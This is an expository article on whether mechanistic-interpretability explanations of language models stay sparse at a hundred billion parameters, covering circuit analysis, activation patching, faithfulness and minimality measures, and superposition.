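# Whether sparse explanations of large language models stay small at a hundred billion parameters

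## The question and the argument behind it

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by describing its internal parts. For a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, a typical explanation lists some of those parts and says what each one does. Researchers test the list by disabling everything not on it and checking whether the behaviour remains. An explanation is *sparse* if it uses few of the available parts and *dense* if it uses a large share of them. The explanations that have passed such tests are mostly sparse, and they mostly concern models that are tiny by present standards. Whether explanations would still be sparse in a model with about 10^11 (a hundred billion) parameters is an open question. It matters in practice because a person can read and check a list of 26 parts, whereas a list with a large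 share of the model's parts is closer to an incomplete copy of the model than to an explanation.

### Parameters and model sizes

A parameter is one of the learned numbers that define a model. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's predictions fit the training text, and after that they stay fixed. Much of the evidence in this field comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 125 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion, according to the paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

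By late 2026, a model with a hundred billion parameters is not unusual. *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) describes a 119-billion-parameter model that Mistral AI calls small. Gillin (2026) reports in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that Amazon's Ergo, released in December, has 1.1 trillion parameters.

The 2026 models just mentioned are all mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. In GPT-3, practically every parameter takes part in every prediction. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative sub-networks ("experts") in a layer, plus a gating function that sends each piece of text to a few of them. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls this the main way production systems separate a model's capacity from the computation needed to run it. Reports on these models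 should therefore give both the total parameters and the active ones, meaning those used for a single piece of text. Mistral Small 4 uses 4 of its 128 experts at a time, which makes 6 billion active parameters. Ergo uses 55 billion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion in total and 5.1 billion active, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) places 114.7 billion of the total in the part of the network that contains the experts. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-120b both have roughly 10^11 parameters, but GPT-3 uses more than thirty times as many for each piece of text.

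### Inside a transformer

All of these models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. The list has 768 numbers in a model the size of GPT-2 small and 12,288 in GPT-3. It starts as a code for the token and its position, and every layer adds something to it. The numbers the model computes for a particular text are its activations. Unlike the parameters, they change with each input.

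Attention heads and neurons add to the stream. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a weight for each earlier position (it "attends" to those with high weights), reads the stream at those positions, and adds a transformed version of what it read to the stream at the current position. Neurons sit in the layer's feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function to get a single number, and adds that number times a fixed direction to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

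GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, so 144 heads. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96, which makes 9,216.

Because the parts only add to the stream, a researcher can remove or replace one part's contribution and run the rest of the model as usual. Nearly every experiment below uses this method.

### Taking one behaviour apart

The standard worked example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The task, called indirect object identification, gives GPT-2 small a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Success is measured by the logit difference, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading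 Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, partly because it can compare its results with so much earlier work on the mechanism.

One can test which heads matter by ablating them, which means replacing a head's output with something uninformative. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set the output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may rely on the head's usual output as a kind of constant. The researchers instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences built on the same template but with three unrelated names. This preserves the head's information about the sentence's grammar but removes any information about which name occurs twice.

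Activation patching is a more pointed version of the same move. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input. The recipe takes three runs, which *PatchLens* (2026) walks through with a pair of prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. It works just as well for John and Mary:

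1. Run the model on a twin of the sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer flips to "John", and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence and note the logit difference.
3. Run it on the original again, but with one head's output overwritten by the value from the twin.

If the third run's output moves towards "John", that head was carrying information about who gave the drink. If nothing changes, the information probably travels by another route, or by several.

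Wang and colleagues refined this into what they called path patching, which changes only the direct route from one head to a chosen destination. This let them start at the output and work backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) contribute most directly to the right answer. They attend strongly to "Mary" and copy whatever they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. Their attention depends on four heads in layers 7 and 8, which steer it away from "John". Those four depend on earlier heads that detect that "John" is repeated and pass on where the name first appeared. Two other heads push against the right answer, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes.

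Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5% when the researchers ablated all three name movers at once. Other heads, which had contributed little before, took over the copying, and the researchers added eight of these backups to the list.

The final circuit (the subset of parts said to produce the behaviour) has 26 of the 144 heads, or 18%. The abstract of the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28. When all the other heads are ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference, a kind of score called faithfulness. The experiments never ablated the feed-forward blocks as part of this test, so all the neurons remain in place and are not included in the count of 26. Each head does its job only at certain positions in the sentence, so if one counts pairs of a head and a position, the circuit shrinks from 18% of the model to 1.1%.

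### Experiment and proof

The check on those 26 heads tested a sample of sentences from 15 templates, using particular ablations. It guarantees nothing about sentences that nobody ran. It can also miss effects within the sample if the researcher changes one site at a time, because some effects appear only when two or more parts change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single-site patching can miss in an idealised setting. For the simplest type of connection, it cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of a certain class of interactions when two sites are involved, and 71.4% when there are five.

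The alternative is formal proof over a whole set of inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme, in which a verifier program takes the explanation and the model's parameters and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the model's performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this to transformers with one layer and one attention head, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The brute-force proof tries all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs, which takes around 2^47 arithmetic operations, and certifies the models' true accuracy, 99.9% on average.

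A good explanation makes a shorter proof possible. In these models the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Using part of that account, Gross and colleagues cut the number of operations by a factor of some four million, to about 2^25, and could still guarantee 95% accuracy. A proof that relied more heavily on the explanation took 2^21 operations and guaranteed only 70%. The guarantee drops because a proof has to treat the parts the explanation leaves out as if they took the values most harmful to the model's accuracy. An experimenter who ablates the same parts to their average makes a much milder assumption. These worst cases compound from one part to the next, which Gross and colleagues identify as a key obstacle.

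*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compared the two standards on small image classifiers. The first requires a circuit to match the full network on sampled images, and the second requires a proof that it matches on every image within a small distance of those samples. For each standard, the search removed units one at a time for as long as the remaining circuit still met it. Circuits found under the first standard also met the second at rates between 9.5% and 46.5%, depending on the dataset, while circuits found under the second always met it by construction. The proved circuits were only a little larger (on handwritten digits, an average of 15.8 neurons against 12.6), but each took about ten minutes to find, compared with a third of a second for the others.

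Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models. So when people call an explanation of a real language model "verified", they almost always mean that it was checked by experiment.

### The argument for dense explanations

A *unit*, in what follows, is whatever an explanation counts: attention heads, neurons, connections, or features that a second network has learned to pick out. The argument then runs:

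1. The explanations that researchers have verified so far are small, and they come from small models.
2. Language models represent concepts in a distributed way. Each concept involves many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts.
3. This spread grows with the size of the model.
4. A minimal explanation, one that nobody can shorten without losing the behaviour, must name every unit that carries the concept.

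Therefore, at 10^11 parameters, minimal explanations are dense.

Premise 1 answers the obvious objection that researchers keep finding small circuits, but it does not support the conclusion by itself. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that circuits often include less than 5% of a model's connections. But they searched for circuits only in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest of these is about 35 times smaller than a model with 10^11 parameters.

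Premise 2 is a claim about how models store information. One familiar version is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If that is right, researchers should expect to find Mary represented by a pattern across many units, which also serve other patterns, rather than by a single "Mary unit".

Premise 3 brings in scale, but it is ambiguous. It could mean that the *number* of units per concept rises as models grow, and Tigges and colleagues found that larger models tend to have circuits with more parts. It could also mean that the *share* of the model's units per concept rises, or at least does not fall. The conclusion is about shares, so the argument requires the second reading.

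The fourth premise concerns what an explanation must include, and the clearest case for it comes from Wang and colleagues. Suppose a model has two parallel circuits, either of which can do the same job alone. An explanation that names only one gets a perfect faithfulness score but is wrong about the model, which uses both. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness, which means that if any set of the circuit's heads is ablated in both the circuit alone and the full model, the two should perform about equally well. A 13-head circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as their full 26-head circuit but clearly less complete. Even the full circuit did not fully pass. When they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by 87% of the original logit difference.

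### The rival argument

The rival argument starts from the same small circuits but reaches the opposite conclusion, because a larger model has more room. GPT-3 has 64 times as many heads as GPT-2 small and a residual stream 16 times as wide, but the sentence about John and Mary is no harder. On this view, models share units between concepts because units are scarce. When more are available, training can produce separate units for separate jobs, and each computation takes up a smaller share of the model.

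There is some evidence of how little the job itself requires. Adhikari, in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models from scratch on a symbolic version of the task, and a single layer with two attention heads solved it perfectly. Mixture-of-experts models, for their part, have a form of the rival argument built into their design. For any one token, about 95% of the parameters of gpt-oss-120b do nothing, so an explanation of that one prediction can leave them out from the start. (An explanation meant to cover many different sentences may still have to bring in many experts.)

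Both arguments are compatible with the number of units growing with scale, but they differ on whether it grows as fast as the model does. If the indirect-object circuit kept its 18% share of the heads, it would have 1,664 heads in GPT-3, while if it kept its count of 26, its share would be 0.3%. These figures are hypothetical, not measured. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, and found a little support for each side. Again only a sparse set of heads wrote directly to the output, but not all of those heads attended to the two names, and the researchers suspected that the heads were doing something more complicated.

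## How the size of an explanation is counted

The figures of 18% and 0.3% at the end of the last section are shares of attention heads, on one task, at one level of faithfulness. A researcher who counts something else can get a figure several hundred times larger or smaller from the same model. "Small" and "sparse" have no definite meaning until someone has made five choices:

1. which unit to count;
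2. whether to report a count or a share of the model;
3. whether the explanation covers one prediction, one task or the whole model;
4. how much of the behaviour the explanation has to reproduce;
5. whether its size includes the cost of describing the units themselves.

### What to count, and out of how many

A finer unit can raise the count and still lower the share, as happened when the indirect-object circuit was counted in pairs of a head and a position. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, uses connections between parts as its unit. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the benchmark converts other units to this scale by counting a whole head or feed-forward block as all its outgoing connections. If a circuit includes only one of the 768 numbers that such a part of GPT-2 small writes, that number counts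 as 1/768 of the part's total.

The conversion makes circuits comparable only by convention. A connection between two feed-forward blocks counts as one, although each block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons that still need explaining. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore describes its benchmark results as less granular than its single-neuron results.

The units in an explanation can differ from the parts the model's designers defined, such as attention heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. In the attention layers, a typical piece spanned several heads. A computation that involves many heads may therefore involve only a few of these pieces.

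The difference between a count and a share matters most when models grow. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the parameters a model needs to predict the next token from the current one alone. They set all other parameters to zero, apart from the embeddings and normalisation, and compared the remaining network's predictions with real two-word statistics. The match stopped improving at roughly 10 million parameters whatever the model's size, up to about a billion parameters, so the share fell as models grew. In a model with 10^11 parameters, the same count would be a share of 0.01%, but nobody has measured that, and few behaviours are as simple as this one.

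### One prediction or the whole model

An explanation of a single prediction can be tiny and worthless. In an extreme example from Bushnaq and colleagues, someone invents a separate unit for every input, and that unit alone reproduces the model's output on that input. Every prediction then has a one-unit explanation, but together the units form a giant lookup table, which a person could write without looking inside the model.

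To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require that ablating any combination of the units not needed for a prediction, even the most damaging combination, has little effect on the output. The units for one input can then be combined with the units for another and still give the right output on both. Their decomposition meets this requirement only partly. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. A 20-step search for damaging ablations reached 0.83, and a 320-step search reached 40.2.

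Small explanations of single predictions can also add up to most of the model. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and traced its predictions to neurons and attention channels. A channel is one of the 64 numbers that a head computes at each position before writing to the residual stream. The model has 36,864 neurons and 9,216 channels, for a total of 46,080 units. By a count described below, a typical prediction rests on 53 of them, or 0.1%, but across 1.5 million predictions, 86% of the units appeared in at least one explanation. The model could fairly be called sparse for one prediction and dense overall. Explanations of a task, like the indirect-object circuit, fall in between, depending on how varied the task is.

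### How faithful is faithful enough

Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. The subtraction denies the circuit credit for what happens without it. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 1, then f is 2/3 rather than 3/4.

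Any cut-off for f is somewhat arbitrary, and the choice can greatly change the measured size of an explanation. In the billion-parameter model that Chang and Bergen tested, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings gave a correlation of 0.959 with the two-word statistics. The best subnetwork reached 0.987, and the correlation levelled off only at around 10 million parameters, several times as many as that 0.17%. Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off by computing f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarising the whole curve.

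Mueller and colleagues use two measures because people want two different things from a circuit. The area under the curve rewards a method for finding parts that help the model give the right answer. The area between the curve and f = 1 measures how closely the circuit imitates the model, so it penalises even a circuit that outperforms the model by leaving out parts that work against the right answer. They consider both goals valid. The disagreement over whether to include such parts comes up again later in this section, with much larger numbers.

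### The cost of describing the units

A list of 65 features is only short for a reader who already knows what the features are. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose measuring an explanation by its description length, the number of bits it takes to send it to someone else. They apply this to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. The cost per token is at most about

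L0 × (B + log2 D)

where L0 is the number of active features, D is the length of the list and B is the number of bits for each feature's strength. The term log2 D is the price of saying *which* feature is active. One autoencoder for GPT-2 small has 65 active features from a list of 25,000. With 7 bits for each strength, that comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376. The comparison flatters the autoencoder a little, since it recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations.

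Fewer active features do not always mean a shorter description. If every possible 128-token text had its own feature, only one feature would be active at a time, but naming it would take about 2,000 bits, and the formula gives a total of 2,006. (The paper prints 13,993, apparently because it multiplied by 7 instead of adding 7.) In an experiment on handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that the shortest descriptions used features resembling pen strokes. With fewer active features, the autoencoder mostly memorised whole digits, and with more, it produced small fragments that meant little by themselves.

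*Evaluating Explanations* likewise measures concision by the bits needed for the active features. Neither calculation includes the bits needed for the list itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this by saying that the list has to be counted only once, however many tokens one explains. But for the GPT-2 small autoencoder, the list holds 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each, or 19.2 million numbers. At 8 bits per number, the bits saved over raw activations would equal the size of the list only after about 39,000 tokens. A list a thousand times longer would add just 10 bits per active feature to each description, but the list itself would take a thousand times as many bits. So an explanation of a very large model could stay short per prediction and still need an enormous list.

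Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a short list of the parameters in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation those parameters perform. They know of no general measure of how simple a computation is.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

The argument for dense explanations is about minimal ones, and that word needs a definition too. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades, from weakest to strongest. A faithful circuit is:

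- *quasi-minimal* if it contains at least one unit whose removal breaks it;
- *locally minimal* if removing any single unit breaks it;
- *subset-minimal* if removing any group of units, of whatever size, breaks it;
- *cardinally minimal* if no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer units.

Their example is a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It has six units:

- v1 = x2
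- v2 = x1
- v3 = x1
- v4 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v6 = x2 ⊕ x2, which is always 0

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is v1 ⊕ v2 ⊕ v3 ⊕ v4 ⊕ v5 ⊕ v6. Two equal values cancel, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the output is x2. A circuit counts as faithful if it also gives x2 for every input.

All six units together are quasi-minimal, because the network fails without v1. Quasi-minimality is a weak guarantee, since the entire network satisfies it. The set {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal, because removing any one unit changes the output. But v1 still gives the right answer when v2 and v3 are removed together.

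The set {v2, v4} outputs x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2), which equals x2, so it is faithful. It is also subset-minimal, because removing either unit or both makes it unfaithful. Alone, v2 outputs x1 and v4 outputs x1 ⊕ x2, and with neither unit the output is always 0. But {v2, v4} is not the smallest explanation, because {v1} is also faithful and has only one unit.

In the fourth premise of the argument for dense explanations, a minimal explanation was one that cannot be shortened without losing the behaviour, a property called subset-minimality. A model can have several such explanations of very different sizes, so finding a dense one would not show that no sparse one exists. Showing that requires cardinal minimality, which means that no other explanation of the behaviour is smaller. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes that proving cardinal minimality by brute force means testing every subset of a circuit's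 connections, which is 8,192 subsets for a circuit of 13 connections and 2^400 for one of 400.

Units in the toy network can cancel each other, so adding v2 to the working circuit {v1} breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding units could never break a faithful circuit, removing them one at a time would always lead to a subset-minimal one. Real language models do not seem to meet this condition. When Oskin removed the main contributors to a prediction in order, removing more units sometimes restored an answer that removing fewer had changed. This happened on 11 to 28% of predictions across the four models checked.

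### Fifty-three units or twenty-four thousand

Cancellation also affects the simplest count, the number of units needed to account for 90% of a prediction. The logit of the predicted token is a sum, so each unit u (a neuron or channel) makes a definite direct contribution κ_u to it. This contribution is the unit's activation multiplied by how strongly its output direction favours that token over the average token. Some contributions are positive and others negative, and their total is N. The embeddings also add a little to the logit, but Oskin leaves them out of N.

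Oskin compares three definitions of n90, the smallest number of units that reaches 90%. In the first two, κ(1), κ(2) and so on are the contributions from the most positive down. In the third, units are in order of absolute size:

- net: κ(1) + … + κ(n) ≥ 0.9 × N
- positives only: κ(1) + … + κ(n) ≥ 0.9 × (the sum of all positive contributions)
- absolute value: |κ(1)| + … + |κ(n)| ≥ 0.9 × (the sum of all |κ_u|)

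A made-up model has ten units with contributions +6, +4, +3, +3, +3, +2, −2, −2, −3 and −4. The positives add up to 21 and the negatives to −11, so the net total N is 10. By the net definition, the target is 90% of N, or 9, which takes the two largest positive units (6 + 4 = 10). Counting positives only, the target is 18.9, which takes five units (6 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 19). The absolute values add up to 32, so the target is 28.8, which takes nine of the ten units.

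The gap is much wider in the trained model because the contributions against the predicted token add up to about twenty times the net. These figures are medians over 115 predictions in which the model gave the predicted token a probability of at least 30%.

| Definition of n90 | Made-up example (10 units) | Oskin's model (46,080 units) | Share of Oskin's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 2 | 53 | 0.1% |
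| Positives only | 5 | 11,974 | 26% |
| Absolute value | 9 | 23,971 | 52% |

The rows differ only in the definition. The explanation is about as sparse as it could reasonably be by the net count, but dense by any standard when counted by absolute value. The other choices matter much less here. Counting whole heads instead of channels reduces the count from 53 to 24. Moving the threshold from 90% to 80% or 99% changes the net count by about a quarter at most, although less confident predictions require more units.

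Oskin also tested the contributors by removing the top-ranked units one at a time at the position in question. The model's answer changed after a median of 13 removals, while removing as many random units rarely changed it. That median covers only 73% of predictions, because in the rest the answer never changed, however many top-ranked units were removed.

The opposite test keeps a few units at that position and sets every other neuron and channel there to zero. Eight units, or 0.017% of the model, are then enough to produce the same answer. Eight random units were not enough for any of the 115 predictions, and the eight largest contributors were enough only 7% of the time.

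The count of eight units covers only one position in the text. The rest of the model runs normally at all the other positions, and attention channels among the eight can still read from those positions. The search that finds the eight units checks at every step whether the model still gives the known answer, so it shows that such a set exists but could not have predicted the answer. Eight is also an upper bound on the size of the smallest such set. The search stops when no single unit can be removed without losing that answer, which guarantees only what Hadad and colleagues call local minimality, and it often finds a different set from a different starting point.

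### Direct contributors and everything upstream

The 53 units are those that write directly to the output, and the count does not cover what caused their activations. A neuron in layer 9 may make the right token more likely only because three neurons in layer 0 detected the word "more", and those three may contribute almost nothing to the output directly.

Oskin therefore traced the 53 backwards. He found the earlier units that supply 90% of the input to each neuron among them, then repeated this for those units until no new ones appeared. The total rose from 53 to 336 after one step and to 736 at the end, which is 1.6% of the model. It grows this slowly because the neurons share many sources. The links are real, since removing a neuron's eight main sources cuts its activation to about a third, while removing eight random earlier units leaves it unchanged.

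736 is a better measure than 53 of whether explanations stay sparse, because an explanation should cover the causes of a prediction as well as its last step. However, the tracing misses whatever the model computed at earlier positions in the text, because it stops at the attention channels that lead there. The traced units are also not sufficient for the prediction. When Oskin kept only those units, the model's answer stayed the same on 60% of predictions, compared with 65% for an equally large set chosen by direct contribution.

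The figure of 736 is itself a net count, in which opposing contributions cancel. Cancellation is far more severe inside the model than at its output. About a dozen sources account for 90% of a neuron's input by net count, but many thousands are needed if contributions are counted by absolute value. That would include a large part of the model just one step back from the 53. A net count is undefined for about a third of the neurons in the graph, because their inputs sum to zero or less.

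### Should opposing contributions cancel?

One argument for letting positive and negative contributions cancel is that only their total reaches the output. If one unit adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, the model's answer is the same as if neither had acted. An absolute count treats both units as part of the reason for the answer, which seems wrong for the one that pushed against it.

This would still be a mistake if the negative contributions were a separate mechanism, such as one that suppresses a tempting wrong answer. Oskin looked for such a mechanism in 100 pairs of contexts that end in the same four tokens but lead to different predictions. If the model suppressed the losing token, that token's negative contributions should be unusually large relative to its positive ones. They were 0.96 times as large, compared with 0.97 for another plausible candidate and 1.02 for a random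 token. About three quarters of the contributions on both sides were the same at every position in every text. The ablation results are consistent with this. Removing the four units with the largest positive contributions lowered the predicted token's logit by 3.6 times the average change in other tokens' logits. For the four largest by absolute value, the ratio was only 2.0.

The first problem with cancelling is that the arithmetic doesn't determine which units cancel which. In the made-up example, the units contributing +6 and +4 add up to the whole net of 10, and the other eight sum to exactly zero. One could say that those eight cancelled one another and that the first two produced the answer. One could equally say that the −4 and −2 cancelled the +6, and that the answer depends on the units contributing +4 and +3. The net definition gives all the credit to the largest units, a convention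 that happens to produce the smallest possible count.

The convention can also give a count that is far too low. In one of Oskin's training runs, four attention channels wrote large constants at every position, and the net count dropped to one or two units. Removing the constants raised it to 94.

A second objection is that units do more than add to the output. When Oskin removed the top contributors, the logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining units behaved differently. Units that a net count leaves out can therefore still matter. The test in which a few units suffice has a related weakness, since setting everything else to zero also removes the units that oppose the answer. When Oskin kept only sets drawn from the direct contributors, the answer was preserved in 33% of cases with the other units at zero, but in 5% with them at their averages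 and 3% with them at values from another input. The smaller sets that the search finds hold up better. A variant of the search needed 18 units when a fixed linear approximation of each layer replaced the missing ones, compared with 16 when they were set to zero.

The net count seems right for identifying which units produced an answer, but not for determining what the model needs to produce it. A complete account of the algorithm would have to include parts that work against the right answer, such as two of the heads in the indirect-object circuit. But the absolute count overstates how much there is to explain, because the part of the opposition that is constant across predictions needs to be described only once. Much of the rest may also need only one description. In Oskin's model, a fixed linear map of a layer's input accounts for 74% of what a typical layer adds to the residual stream.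 Such a map involves nearly every unit, so it is dense by any count of units. Its description is the same for every prediction, though still long, at about 590,000 numbers per layer.

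## Distributed representations and what they imply

The linear map in Oskin's model involves nearly every unit, and the second premise of the argument for dense explanations is that concepts are spread out in a similar way. To infer the size of an explanation from this premise, we need to know which units the explanation may refer to. For a model with 10^11 parameters, we also need to know whether concepts become more or less spread out as models grow.

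### Local and distributed codes

The idea of distributed representation comes from connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units and flourished in the 1980s. Touretzky and Hinton, who built a rule-following system out of a neural network, described it as the second premise does, with activity in many units standing for each symbol and each unit contributing to many symbols. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes the opposite, a local representation, in which each entity has its own computing element, such as a "Mary unit" for Mary.

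Other researchers used the word "distributed" differently. The philosopher Tim van Gelder surveyed their definitions in his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, and concluded that the essential property is that several contents share the same space, so that a single state of the network represents all of them at once. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* quotes his later view that this covers "virtually all paradigm cases of distribution". This definition requires contents to share units. The argument for dense explanations also needs each content to be spread over many units, and one property can occur without the other.

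Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note with the same title as the 1986 chapter, separates two ideas with an example from neuroscience. Suppose a network must represent 16 objects, made up of four shapes in four colours:

- A local code uses 16 neurons, one per object.
- A compositional code uses eight, one for each shape and one for each colour. A green square switches on two of them.
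- A dense code uses four, because four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns.

Olah argues that the last two of these codes use competing strategies, rather than being successive steps toward a more distributed representation. The compositional code spreads each object over two neurons, and each neuron still has one meaning. In the dense code, no neuron means anything by itself, and a later neuron usually cannot pick out "green" by taking a weighted sum. Only the dense code makes it hard to find a short list of meaningful neurons. It also restricts which features can occur together, because m on-off neurons can store m features that combine freely, or exponentially many that never occur together, but not both.

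### Redundancy, shared neurons and superposition

Redundancy and distribution are easy to confuse because in both cases many units carry information about the same thing, but they have opposite effects on the size of a sufficient set. The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit are redundant. Van Gelder's encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, lists an extreme form called equipotentiality, in which any part of the resources can represent the whole item. If ten units each hold a full copy, one is enough, whereas if a pattern is spread evenly over ten units, keeping five of them halves the signal.

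A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several concepts, is also weak evidence that a network is short of dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features start out on two neurons, one each. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions remain at right angles, and rotating back recovers the original code. Shi and colleagues also review experiments on networks with enough dimensions for every feature to have its own. Some neurons still responded to several features, because random starting weights pushed those features towards the same neuron and training could keep them there. This weakens the rival argument, which depends on the assumption that models share neurons because neurons are scarce.

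Superposition, as interpretability researchers now use the term, is narrower than van Gelder's because it requires more features than dimensions, but it does not require each feature to be spread across several units. In another example from Shi and colleagues, a single unit carries two features, the first as +1 and the second as −1. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately is wrong only when both are active, about once in 10,000 inputs. It recovers 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder recovers half.

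### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such codes by themselves. Their simplest network compresses five features into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct all five. A feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

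where x holds the five features, h the two numbers, W the learned weights and b a learned bias. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training penalises errors on some features more than on others, to make those features more important.

When every feature is always active, the network gives each of the two most important features its own dimension and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five and arranges them as a regular pentagon. The versions that Elhage and colleagues trained without the ReLU stored only as many features as they had dimensions, however rare the features were.

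Suppose only one feature in the pentagon is active, at strength 1. Reading along either neighbouring direction, 72 degrees away, gives cos 72° = 0.31 instead of 0, and reading along either of the two farther directions gives −0.81. These errors are called interference. The ReLU removes the negative errors, and a negative bias can remove the small positive ones, although it also weakens the true signal.

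The method fails when too many features are active together. Shi and colleagues consider three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, the network can recover it exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no active features.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparse ones. If so, a language model would have a sparse explanation, but the units of that explanation would be directions in the model's activations instead of neurons. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy models to real networks.

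### How many directions fit, and how much they interfere

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions with no overlap, but if a small overlap is acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give a standard proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They set every coordinate of each direction to +1/√d or −1/√d at random, so the overlap of two directions is an average of d random signs. The size of this overlap is typically about 1/√d, and it exceeds a limit μ with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). A set of m directions has about m²/2 pairs, so if m is below exp(dμ²/4), there is some chance that no pair exceeds μ. A set of m directions with every overlap within the limit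 must therefore exist.

The same picture implies that features interfere with each other. Suppose k features are active at strength 1, and we read a different feature along its own direction. Each active feature adds an error of about 1/√d with a random sign. These errors partly cancel, so their sum grows as √k rather than k, and the reading is off by about √(k/d).

The table applies these formulas to the widths of GPT-2 small and GPT-3. The last row assumes a list of 25,000 features, as in the GPT-2 small autoencoder described earlier, and treats a feature as present if its reading exceeds 0.5. All the figures are calculations for random directions, not measurements.

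| | d = 768 | d = 12,288 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical overlap of two directions | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Directions guaranteed to fit with every overlap below 0.2 | about 2,200 | about 10^53 |
| Interference from 100 active features | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Features wrongly read as present | about 2,000 | about 0.0004 |

With 100 active features, a simple threshold would almost never fail at the larger width but would be useless at the smaller one. A model of the smaller width would need better-chosen directions or a cleverer way of reading them. The size of the interference depends on how many features are active at once. Increasing the number of features the model can represent doesn't make the interference larger, but it does add more chances for a false reading.

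### Dense in one basis, sparse in another

Suppose a model stores "Mary" as a random direction. Even counting the largest coordinates first, about 45% of them are needed to account for 90% of the direction's squared length. That is around 340 of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small's residual stream, or nearly 1,400 of one layer's 3,072 neurons if the direction lies in that space instead. The representation is dense in both cases, but it is a single item in a list of features that includes the Mary direction.

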